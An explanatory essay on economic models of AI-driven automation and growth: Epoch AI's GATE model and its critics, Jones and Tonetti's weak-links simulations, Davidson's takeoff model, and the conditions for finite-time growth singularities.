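β = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

Each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points. On Davidson's curve, later increases add more than earlier ones. GATE also covers physical tasks and assumes that computing alone is enough to automate them.

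All three settings are uncertain. Epoch AI bases the 10^36.5 FLOP requirement on Cotra's biological anchors report, which assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts FLOP with 2025 software. At GATE's rate of software progress, one FLOP with 2025 software is equivalent to about 13 with 2020 software, so the requirement is about an order of magnitude stricter than the same number would be in Davidson's model. The point where the share starts to rise comes from a guess that AI will automate substantially more after another decade of growth in training compute. Epoch AI calls the evidence for this guess weak.

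Epoch AI chose the initial 10 percent mainly so that computing spending in the model would be a realistic fraction of output, about 0.1 percent. Epoch also cites a finding by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation changed the task content of production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017. The initial figure is not a count of tasks or an estimate of what chatbots can do.

Running an AI for longer can make up for some missing training. In *GATE*, using 100 times as much compute to run an AI has the same effect as using 10 times as much to train it. This substitution is limited to 100,000 times as much compute for running, which is equivalent to about 316 times as much for training. The next table shows what this costs with early-2025 prices and software, excluding the extra cost of buying chips quickly.

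| Automatable share | Training needed for cheap running | Chips per worker replaced | Training needed with the longest running | Chips per worker replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10^31.9 | $0.50 | 10^29.4 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | $32 | 10^30.7 | $3.2 million |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | $2,000 | 10^32.0 | $200 million |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | $1 million | 10^34.0 | $100 billion |

The costs are for the hardest task at each share of tasks automated, and they fall as chips and software improve. GATE counts a task as automatable once AI could do it with the longest allowed run time, even if nobody would pay for that. The planner can leave such tasks to people until more training makes them cheaper to automate, so the share of tasks that are automatable can be well above the share that AI does.

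### Following one extra dollar

Suppose training has just reached about 10^28 FLOP, so that the automatable share is about to rise, and the world is adding half its stock of chips each year. An extra dollar then buys only 12.5 cents' worth of chips, because the last chips bought cost much more than average. Those chips perform about 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP a year.

If the planner uses the extra chips to run AI on tasks it can already do, they replace about 16 more workers on the hardest of those tasks. But the easiest 10 percent of tasks already have about three trillion digital workers, compared with 3.6 billion human workers in the whole economy. If computing earns 0.1 percent of world output, the extra chips earn about $1.40 a year.

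If the planner uses the same chips and software for training instead, a year's use raises the automatable share of tasks by about 8 × 10^−13. People around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, including about $41 from the newly automatable tasks. AI still needs chips to do those tasks, but training is clearly the better use of the dollar. Its advantage shrinks as training grows. Once training reaches 10^30 FLOP, the same chips and software would raise the share by a hundredth as much.

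The last step is production. People and digital workers add up within each automated task, while only people do the others:

effective labour = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × K^0.35

X is the number of human and digital workers on a task, and K is ordinary capital. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61, slightly below Davidson's value. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, and output rises. The planner can then consume the added output or invest it in further automation.

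### Why growth surges early

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about half a percent of what GATE's chips could perform in a year. By using all of these chips for training, the planner could raise total training compute about 200-fold in one year without buying more. This helps explain the default results, since automation starts to spread after an increase of about 230-fold. In Davidson's simulation, the largest run's share of the world's chips can grow only gradually and up to a cap, but GATE treats all training as one continuous run with no such limit.

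The planner also buys chips long before they pay for themselves. When Epoch AI launched *GATE*, it reported that the planner could spend more than 10 percent of world output on computing, about 50 times the actual level, mostly by moving investment away from ordinary capital. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put all AI investment in the first year at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. They argue that this could be worthwhile because AI would take over much of the $50 trillion that people now earn. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months would repay the $25 trillion, before any discounting.

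Davidson's investors, by contrast, wait for the 6 percent threshold and never calculate what full automation would be worth.

The next table shows how much of the economy can be automated when growth passes each level. The last column gives the results with three optional obstacles to investment and job changes, described below.

| World growth | Automatable share, default settings | Automatable share, all three obstacles |
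|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Below 30% | Below 40% |
| 20% a year | About 30% | Above 40% |
| 30% a year | About 50 to 70% | Near 100% |

Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation, and concluded that Baumol effects are weaker than they had expected. But growth at a given share also depends on how quickly the share is rising. Suppose automation spreads from 10 to 50 percent of tasks, AI is unlimited on the automated ones, displaced workers all move, and ordinary capital stays fixed. GATE's production function then gives these results:

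| σ | Output becomes | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years | Yearly growth if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.6 times larger | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times larger | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.61 (default) | 2.6 times larger | 21% | 2.5% |
| 0.83 | 9.9 times larger | 58% | 5.9% |

The lowest and highest values are the limits of GATE's allowed range. Even very strong bottlenecks leave growth at 10 percent a year if the change takes five years, while the default σ produces ordinary growth if it takes 40 years. The early surge therefore reflects the planner's enormous investment as much as Baumol effects.

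### Which settings matter most

According to Epoch AI, the most important settings are the compute needed for full automation, the size of the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The first two determine when automation starts to spread and how fast it then spreads. GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the 2025 training run and full automation. In the table, both training figures assume the longest running.

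| Requirement for full automation | Gap as a fraction of the distance | Training when the share starts to rise | Training for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 0.55 | 10^26.5 | 10^30.5 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 0.55 (default) | 10^28.1 | 10^34.0 |
| 10^41 | 0.55 | 10^30.1 | 10^38.5 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.4 | 10^29.7 | 10^34.0 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.8 | Already passed in 2025 | 10^34.0 |

In GATE, raising the requirement for full automation delays the automation of the first new tasks as well as the last ones. This avoids the oddity in Davidson's curve, where making the hardest tasks harder can make the easiest ones easier. But if a user raises the requirement because of evidence that only the last tasks are very hard, the first ones will also be delayed unless the user adjusts the gap too.

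Epoch AI's documentation and technical paper give different values for the returns to research, one of the model's most important settings. The documentation gives 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper imply about 1.8 and 0.44. The paper seems to have adjusted one exponent for the rising price of research without adjusting the other. If spending on software research grew by 20 percent a year, software efficiency would eventually grow by 25 percent a year with a value of 1.25 and 9 percent with a value of 0.44, as long as it stayed far below its ceiling.

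Adjustment costs matter most when the planner wants to invest quickly. With the default exponent of 4, adding as many chips in a year as already exist costs 10 times the normal price. This multiple falls to 4.3 with an exponent of 3 and rises to 24 with an exponent of 5. The planner would respond to higher adjustment costs by spreading purchases over more years.

The three optional obstacles address reasons why actual investors and workers might behave differently:

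- Companies may keep only part of the benefit of their research. This option reduces the apparent return to research, by a factor of 10 in Potlogea and Ho's test.
- Investors may doubt that AI will ever do everything. In the test, they see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. Once it passes 30 percent, they know that full automation is possible.
- Workers may be unable to change tasks. The option takes this to the extreme, so nobody ever moves to a new task.

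With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. On their own, doubts about research returns barely change investment in 2025, probably because they do not make chips less attractive. Adding doubts about full automation lowers investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output. But these investors still think full automation is as likely as not, so the test provides little evidence about people who consider it very unlikely.

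### The projections for 2025 to 2027

The default projections were far too high from the first year. GATE projects $25 trillion in spending for 2025, 125 times the roughly $200 billion it assumes AI companies spent in 2024. The $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project is 2 percent of the 2025 projection. For the 2027 projection to come true, world economic growth would have to rise from its recent average of about 3 percent to 23 percent. Potlogea and Ho consider that extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand, because industries worldwide, including mining and cleaning, would have to expand by an average of about a quarter in a year.

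Chip supply has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. Running constantly at full speed, the chips shipped in the third quarter could perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year, six times GATE's starting stock. This overstates the difference, because Epoch AI set the starting stock at about a tenth of its estimate of theoretical capacity. With the same reduction, one supplier's shipments in one quarter would still equal about 60 percent of the starting stock.

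Epoch AI expected the model's investment in the early years to differ from actual investment, because the model calculates the best investment from 2025 onwards and is not fitted to what investors were already doing. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and investors' tendency to copy one another, but say it is not entirely clear which matters most. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak while the gap is unexplained, since investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

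The error also affects later years. If investment is much lower than the planner chooses, automation spreads more slowly, and growth at 30 percent automation would probably be below 20 percent a year.

### What the reviewers criticised

Epoch AI published a detailed review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised the model and recommended publication. One of his main objections is that σ never changes. An AI that does routine work today may help experienced staff, but a later one might supervise or replace them. Benzell and Fradkin add that a single σ makes trimming hedges and driving a bus as hard to substitute for each other as any other two tasks. They also doubt that automating a task always saves labour. For example, software transcribes their podcast, but they would probably have had no transcript without it.

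*GATE* acknowledges that one fixed σ is too simple and that the model leaves out new tasks, which Golub also wanted the paper to discuss. Epoch AI left them out because they would make the model much harder to solve. Golub's objection seems more serious for the results at high levels of automation, since AI will have changed more by then.

Golub also questioned the phrase "labour accumulation", because chips and algorithms accumulate, while digital workers exist only when someone runs them. Epoch AI keeps the phrase, which doesn't affect the equations, as a metaphor to emphasise that AI could eventually replace every kind of labour.

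A more important disagreement is about investment incentives. GATE's option for research returns assumes that companies invest too little because others benefit from their discoveries. Golub points out that companies may invest too much if each hopes to win a monopoly, and that their research may create dangers for which they do not pay. Potlogea and Ho accept that anyone deciding whether to increase AI investment should weigh such harms. GATE does not include them, so its "best" level of investment is best only in terms of consumption.

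In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead criticised the model as too conservative. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. The model also leaves out the computing that AI companies use for experiments, which Greenblatt thought was more than they used for either training or useful work.

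The research equation supports this criticism. In GATE, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. The equation leaves out the possibility that a million AI researchers would get more progress from each dollar. In Davidson's simulation, this effect more than halves the length of takeoff. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software cannot improve explosively in GATE unless the whole economy grows by something like 1,000 percent a year.

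Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as one reason to take the results seriously. But the errors may not cancel out, because leaving out AI researchers could make the model too slow late in the transition, while assuming a planner with perfect foresight makes it too fast at the beginning. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* also criticizes the model for ignoring regulation, law and social resistance. These may be the most important factors if AI does not advance extremely fast.

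### Near and after full automation

Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation. Training is valuable in the model because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, or do them more cheaply. Once AI can do all of them cheaply, further training has no value and the planner stops it. In reality, companies might keep training AI to do things that no person can do, such as design materials that human scientists would never find.

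The model also holds general technology constant, so AI adds workers but never improves medicine, farming or construction methods. Growth therefore tends to level off after full automation instead of continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI considered letting AI improve general technology, but for many settings consumption would then grow without limit, and the program could not compare plans.

A single measure of effective compute may be misleading for very large training runs. *GATE* cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that the time chips need to exchange data could severely limit runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Under the model's default settings, full automation takes at least 10^34 effective FLOP. Even with software at its ceiling, this would require a run of 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within the range where those limits may apply.

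The program can also fail to find the best plan, especially when σ is close to 1 or very low, or when the gap is very narrow. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and run the model again. If the result changes a lot, the search has probably failed.

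## Whether the last tasks are ever automated

In *GATE* and in Davidson's simulation, enough computing eventually lets AI do everything, because the curve linking compute to tasks ends at 100 percent. Growth theorists consider three long-run cases:

- Machines take over every task by some date.
- The share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.
- People always do some of the tasks, perhaps 3 or 5 percent.

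When tasks are complements, these cases end very differently, even though 97 percent and 100 percent automation sound similar.

### Steady growth while people do fewer and fewer tasks

Aghion and colleagues show that automation can continue forever without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1 percent of people's remaining tasks every year, the share left to people halves about every 69 years but never reaches zero. In their simulation, which starts with no automation, growth settles at a steady rate and the capital share levels off at about one third.

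Growth continues because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. When the remaining tasks shrink by 1 percent, each of them gets 1 percent more labour, and there are also fewer weak links holding back output. In the long run,

growth of output per person = automation rate / (1 − σ)

With an automation rate of 1 percent and a σ of 0.5, output per person grows by 2 percent a year.

Automation still raises the capital share, while investment lowers it by making what machines produce cheaper. The next table shows how much capital the economy needs for these two effects to balance when σ is 0.5 and a third of income goes to capital.

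| Tasks done by machines | Units of capital per unit of labour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 162 |
| 99% | about 19,600 |
| 99.9% | about 2 million |

Near full automation, capital per worker has to grow about a hundredfold each time the share left to people falls tenfold. That fall takes 230 years at an automation rate of 1 percent, and 230 years of 2 percent growth multiplies capital by about a hundred. The balance is not a coincidence. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. For example, if they invest 21 percent and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the economy ends up with three years' worth of output in capital, and a third of income goes to its owners. (If automation is too fast for investment to keep up, the capital share rises to 100 percent instead.)

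This result assumes that automation is the only kind of technical progress, so a tractor never gets better once it has replaced the farm worker. Aghion and colleagues call this too extreme. When they let technology improve by 2 percent a year and choose a path of automation that keeps the capital share constant, growth accelerates because a larger part of the economy benefits from reinvestment. They also simulate an economy that alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without any. This economy has periods of slow growth with a high capital share, somewhat like the recent United States.

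The same reasoning applies to research. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and σ is 0.5, effective research effort grows by 4 percent a year with no additional researchers. Under the semi-endogenous equation with λ = 1 and φ = 2, technology can then improve by 2 percent a year forever. If the automation of research stops partway, the economy gets a one-time gain, and in the long run technology improves only as fast as growth in the number of researchers allows.

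### How long the last tasks take

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in US private business in 2023, and that machines had been taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year. If that rate continues,

years needed = ln(19 / percentage left) / automation rate

| Automation rate | Until 5% is left | Until 1% is left | Until 0.1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
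| 0.85% a year (half the estimate) | 157 years | 346 years | 617 years |
| 1.7% a year | 79 years | 173 years | 309 years |
| 4% a year (computer industry) | 33 years | 74 years | 131 years |

When the share of tasks not yet automated falls by 1.7 percent a year, it takes longer to go from 5 to 1 percent than from 19 to 5 percent, although far fewer tasks are automated. But each year contributes about equally to growth, because growth depends on the proportion by which the remaining share falls. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4 percent a year throughout.

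### Machines that keep improving

Benjamin Jones and Liu's 2024 model allows machines to improve and still produces steady growth. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, automation raises the capital share while better machines lower it, so growth can be balanced even when people still do many of the tasks. In the full model, innovation drives automation.

A simplified version shows how demanding this balance is. If machines are equally good at every task they do, a steady capital share requires

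machine improvement = automation rate / (1 − σ) × share left to people / share automated

With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, machines have to improve by 2.4 percent a year when they do half the tasks, but by only about 0.6 percent when they do 81 percent. The required rate falls almost to zero near full automation.

The requirement is easier to meet if machines are worse at the tasks they take over later. Each machine can then improve while average productivity across all automated tasks stays about the same. This could be why Benjamin Jones and Liu find so little growth in that average in manufacturing since 1960.

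### How Jones and Tonetti simulate the future

In these models, the automation rate is an assumption or depends on a careful balance. Jones and Tonetti instead let it come out of a simulation, which works as a loop:

1. The economy has a stock of ideas, which makes both machines and people more productive, but machines much more so.
2. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. As machines improve and wages rise, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty.
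3. Output grows, and a fixed share of it pays for research, which adds to the stock of ideas. Research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production automates research too.

They choose most of the numbers to fit US private business. The capital shares and automated shares have to match their estimates for 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, and machines have to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The stock of ideas grows by 1 percent a year at first. Doubling it makes machines about 17.5 times as productive at each task, but people only 1.4 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, so after each doubling, research spending has to be eight times as high to keep the stock growing at the same rate.

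Some inputs do not come from data. Jones and Tonetti choose "via introspection" to have people improve by 0.5 percent a year. They also choose the long-run case, since no historical data can show whether machines will ever do the hardest tasks. They try all three:

| | All tasks automated | Share left to people shrinks towards zero | 3% of tasks never automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Rises to 100% | Stays around 36% | Falls to zero |
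| Growth in the long run | Explodes | Rises slowly towards 19% a year | Falls towards 0.5% a year |

In the last column, the owners of machines earn nothing even though machines do 97 percent of the tasks. This is because capital becomes so abundant that another machine adds almost nothing to output, while the 3 percent of tasks that only people can do become extremely valuable. The economy can then grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

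Jones uses two jobs to illustrate the same difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can make the rest more valuable. AI could do an Uber driver's entire job, however, which would push drivers' wages down.

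### Why the three futures look alike for 75 years

With these settings, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Early on, people still do so many tasks that it makes little difference whether their share will end at 3 percent, at zero or somewhere in between.

The size of the permanent human share determines how long this lasts. If machines became unlimited at everything else, output per worker could rise by a factor of

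(19 / percentage left)^(1/(1−σ)) × (1 / labour share in 2023)^(σ/(1−σ))

The first part comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks, and the second from removing any shortage of machines. The table uses a σ of 0.3 and a labour share of 58 percent, and assumes that people themselves do not improve.

| Tasks people always do | Maximum output per worker, compared with 2023 | Years to reach this share at 1.7% a year |
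|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 times | 14 |
| 5% | 8.5 times | 79 |
| 3% | 18 times | 109 |
| 1% | 85 times | 173 |

With a limit of 3 percent, the economy can grow for about a century before it nears the limit, but with a limit of 15 percent, growth would start to suffer within a couple of decades. The finding that the three futures look alike therefore depends on choosing 3 percent.

It is hard to say what the right figure is. Jones and Tonetti list work that people might do for at least several more decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building, or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, but this work could still be automated eventually. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Benjamin Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can solve. Past machines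 were much less general than AI, though, so history is weaker evidence about the hardest tasks than about most others.

People could also have work forever if they keep inventing new tasks, but the simulation does not allow for this. In a model where every task is essential, adding a task can reduce output, which makes little sense for an invention. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. Tilling soil, for example, counts as the same task whether it is done by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and say that many of its predictions were the same.

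### What changed between drafts

The projections have changed considerably during 2026.

| | January draft | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 5 points a year | 3.6 points a year |
| Other productivity growth at the start | −1.5% a year | −0.6% a year |
| Output per person in 2060, compared with the old trend | 19% higher | 13% higher |
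| Long-run growth if the human share shrinks towards zero | Explodes | 19% a year |

Jones and Tonetti's January draft also projected output 4 percent above trend by 2040, a figure that critics often repeat. Lowering σ slows the projections in two ways. The remaining tasks hold back output more, and the estimate of how fast machines have been improving falls, because slower improvement then fits the same history. The change turns an economic explosion into steady growth of 19 percent a year, which is still several times faster than any large economy has grown for long.

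The March draft's figure for 2060, output 13 percent above trend, may be too high. If growth rose evenly from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, output would be about 8 percent above trend in 2060 and about 15 percent above in 2075, so 13 percent fits the later date better. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth is slightly faster and the 13 percent becomes 15.

Part of the acceleration also comes from an assumption about "other productivity growth", which covers everything apart from machines and people getting better at tasks, including how well the economy allocates its resources. This term starts out negative, and Jones and Tonetti assume that it slowly rises to zero. In the March draft, that rise alone eventually adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, about as much as the entire increase in growth up to 2075. How much of the increase up to 2075 comes from automation therefore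 depends on how quickly the term approaches zero.

### Moore's law everywhere

The March draft adds a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry. They gain on people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, and the initial automation rate is about 4 percent. Each idea improves machines much more, though research doesn't produce ideas any faster at first. Doubling the stock of ideas makes machines about a thousand times as productive. Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

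| | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 4.2% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Output per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In the March draft, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti consider even this timeline slow, because weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

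The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already more than twice the historical rate, but actual growth was not that high. The dates are better read as 10, 20 or 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve this quickly. If they started in 2027, growth would approach 10 percent in the late 2040s.

The "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario is also less extreme than its name suggests. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. By Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines' advantage over people contributed at least 3.9 points, and people's improvement and other sources contributed up to 9. The scenario uses the minimum for machines and keeps people's improvement at 0.5 percent. It would be faster if better machines accounted for more of the industry's progress.

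### Will AI keep to the old pace?

Bayesian Investor objects that data on past automation cannot show the effect of AI. The post argues that AI began to learn in a general way that carries over between tasks about ten years ago, but was still too small to affect data that end between 2017 and 2023. It cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects similar progress in physical work, where ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

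This disagreement is mostly about inputs, as the post acknowledges. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over roughly 20 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, about 12 times the historical rate. METR's results are good evidence that software work is changing much faster than the historical average, but they provide little evidence about work in kindergartens or electrical wiring. The prediction about robots assumes that the same trend holds for physical work like this.

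Jones and Tonetti's main answer is the computer scenario, though they regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect the future to mix them. Jones also points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Those inventions never raised growth much above 2 percent, but Jones suggests they may have kept it from falling. AI could then be the latest invention needed just to maintain that rate.

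The self-driving example shows that a long time can pass between a demonstration and wide use. But driving was one of the first hard physical tasks developers tried to automate with machine learning, and later ones could go faster if AI helps with the engineering. The computer scenario also answers only part of the objection, because its machines improve at the rate an industry did between 1987 and 2017, which is still an extrapolation from technology from before modern AI.

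The historical rate of 1.7 percent is also uncertain, because it comes from a language model's answers. Halving it would double every waiting time in the table above, cut the part of growth that comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks from 2.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year, and make an eventual explosion less likely. The repeat measurements that Jones and Tonetti plan would reveal random errors, but not a mistake that the language model makes every time.

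### What the simulation leaves out about AI

Coey argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. All ideas go into a single stock, so the simulation cannot represent AI research that mainly produces better AI. A new idea also improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so companies cannot direct their research at the weak links. The equation for finding ideas also stays the same, although AI might make it easier to combine earlier discoveries or choose promising experiments.

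These omissions all make the projections slower. Coey proposes changes to the model but does not simulate them, so the size of the effect is unclear. Directed research seems especially important because it would affect the hardest tasks, and the results depend largely on how fast machines improve at those tasks.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that grows through its own investment. This would matter less than it may seem, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would make a difference if they could do tasks that other machines do badly, or if investment in them grew very quickly. The simulation does not allow for an investment boom, because 20 percent of output goes to new capital every year, whatever the return.

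*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which advances in one field of research help others. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

In Balsinde's summary of their February talk, Jones and Tonetti suggest that slow growth may give people time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks. But Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the dangers. A large rise in output requires machines to do nearly every task, but an AI that is extremely good at software engineering alone could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

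### Why Davidson's takeoff is so much faster

Davidson also treats tasks as complements, but his median forecast for going from 20 to 100 percent automation of cognitive tasks is about three years. The two models use different values of σ, which explains some of the gap between them. The next table shows how fast output per person would grow while the share of tasks left to people fell from 19 to 5 percent, if there were enough machines to do the automated tasks.

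| | Over 79 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.4% a year | 46% a year |
| σ = 2/3 (Davidson) | 5.2% a year | 123% a year |

Changing σ roughly doubles or triples the growth rate, while changing the speed of automation raises it about twentyfold. (Nobody could build enough machines in five years to reach the rates in the last column, so the real difference would be smaller.)

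The two models require machines to improve by similar amounts. In Davidson's best guess, AI goes from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks when effective compute rises 10,000-fold. In the March draft of Jones and Tonetti, if the work a dollar buys from machines rose 10,000-fold relative to the work it buys from people, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19 to about 1.3 percent.

The speed of that improvement differs greatly. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, machines gain 3.6 percent a year on people and rising wages add about 2 percent, so a 10,000-fold improvement takes more than 160 years. In Davidson's rough calculation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips, so it grows 10,000-fold in roughly eight years even without AI's help. The comparison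 is only approximate, because a training run with ten times the compute does not make an AI ten times cheaper at each task. Still, it suggests that they disagree mainly about whether automation will follow the growth of computing or the slower improvement of machines in general.

The models also cover different things. Jones and Tonetti's rate includes physical labour and decades of delay while factories and offices reorganise, but Davidson's simulation leaves out both.

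The economy could therefore follow one model in cognitive work and the other in physical work. Suppose half of the tasks people still do are cognitive, and AI automates all of them within ten years while machines take over physical tasks at the old rate of 1.7 percent a year. The share of tasks left to people would fall from 19 to about 8 percent. With σ at 0.3, output per person would grow by about 13 percent a year during that decade, if displaced office workers could do physical work and there were enough machines. People would then have only physical tasks left, and growth would fall back to about 2.4 percent a year until robots improved.

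## When growth becomes infinite in finite time

In Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, output becomes infinite before 2060. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of finite-time singularity, in which output passes every finite level before a definite date, a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, so output never becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues think the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was predicting Type II in 1993, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects Type I around 2045.

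Other writers call growth explosive when it is only very fast. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, a rate that would never produce a singularity if it stayed constant. It finds that growth this fast is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

The table compares three economies that each start with an output of 1.

| | After 25 years | After 40 years | After 49 years | After 50 years |
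|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 10% a year | 12 | 55 | 134 | 148 |
| Growth starts at 2% and doubles every 35 years (Type I) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Growth starts at 2% and doubles whenever output doubles (Type II) | 2 | 5 | 50 | Infinite |

The third economy is poorer than the first until about four months before its output becomes infinite.

### Solving for the date

The simplest equation with a singularity is

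dX/dt = g × X^Φ

X is output, which starts at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate at any time, g × X^(Φ−1). If Φ is 1, this rate is constant. As output grows, the rate falls if Φ is below 1 and rises if Φ is above 1.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by X^Φ and integrate from time 0 to time t. For Φ above 1, this gives

X = 1 / (1 − (Φ − 1) × g × t)^(1/(Φ−1))

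Output becomes infinite when the expression in the large brackets reaches zero, which happens at

t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)

The third economy in the table has Φ = 2 and g = 2 percent, so its growth becomes infinite in 50 years. That would take 500 years if Φ were 1.1 and 1,000 years if Φ were 1.05. If Φ is 1 or below, growth does not become infinite in finite time.

Output can become infinite in a finite time because each doubling is quicker than the one before. When Φ is 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

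*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a singularity needs infinitely many rounds of improvement within a finite time. There is therefore no singularity if every generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to build, even when each is vastly better than the last. In the paper's example, based on Moore's law, AI does the research that keeps chips improving, and research speeds up in step with the chips. Doublings might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and computing power would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling could take less than a week, computing power would still be finite after four years, although it would be doubling 52 times a year.

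### Automating all of production or all of research

If machines do every task in production, output is Y = A × K, where A is technology and K is capital. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate is then

growth of technology + investment rate × A − rate at which capital wears out

Suppose people invest 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. If A, the yearly output from each unit of capital, starts at one half, the economy grows by 2 + 10 − 5 = 7 percent. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 17 percent, and after another 35 years it is 37 percent. This is a Type I explosion, and it depends on technology continuing to improve, because with a constant A growth would stay at 5 percent.

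Automating research can produce a Type II explosion, even if people still do all the production. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. But the explosion happens only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With λ at 1, research effort must rise by φ percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology to keep the rate of progress constant. With only research automated, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to about 1 percent more machines for research, so an explosion requires φ to be below 1.

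### Explosions without full automation

Aghion and colleagues also find that a singularity may not require full automation of anything. This result assumes Zeira's production function, in which σ is exactly 1. Let β_Y be the automated share of production tasks and β_R the automated share of research tasks. The condition for a singularity is then

β_R > φ × (1 − β_Y)

By Zeira's multiplier, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by 1/(1 − β_Y) percent. Machines do only part of the research, so research effort rises by β_R/(1 − β_Y) percent. The condition is met if this is more than φ percent, because each improvement in technology then leads to a larger one.

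The table shows the share of research that machines would have to exceed if φ is 1 and if φ is 3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume.

| Share of production automated | Research share needed if φ = 1 | Research share needed if φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 200% (impossible) |
| 50% | 50% | 150% (impossible) |
| 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

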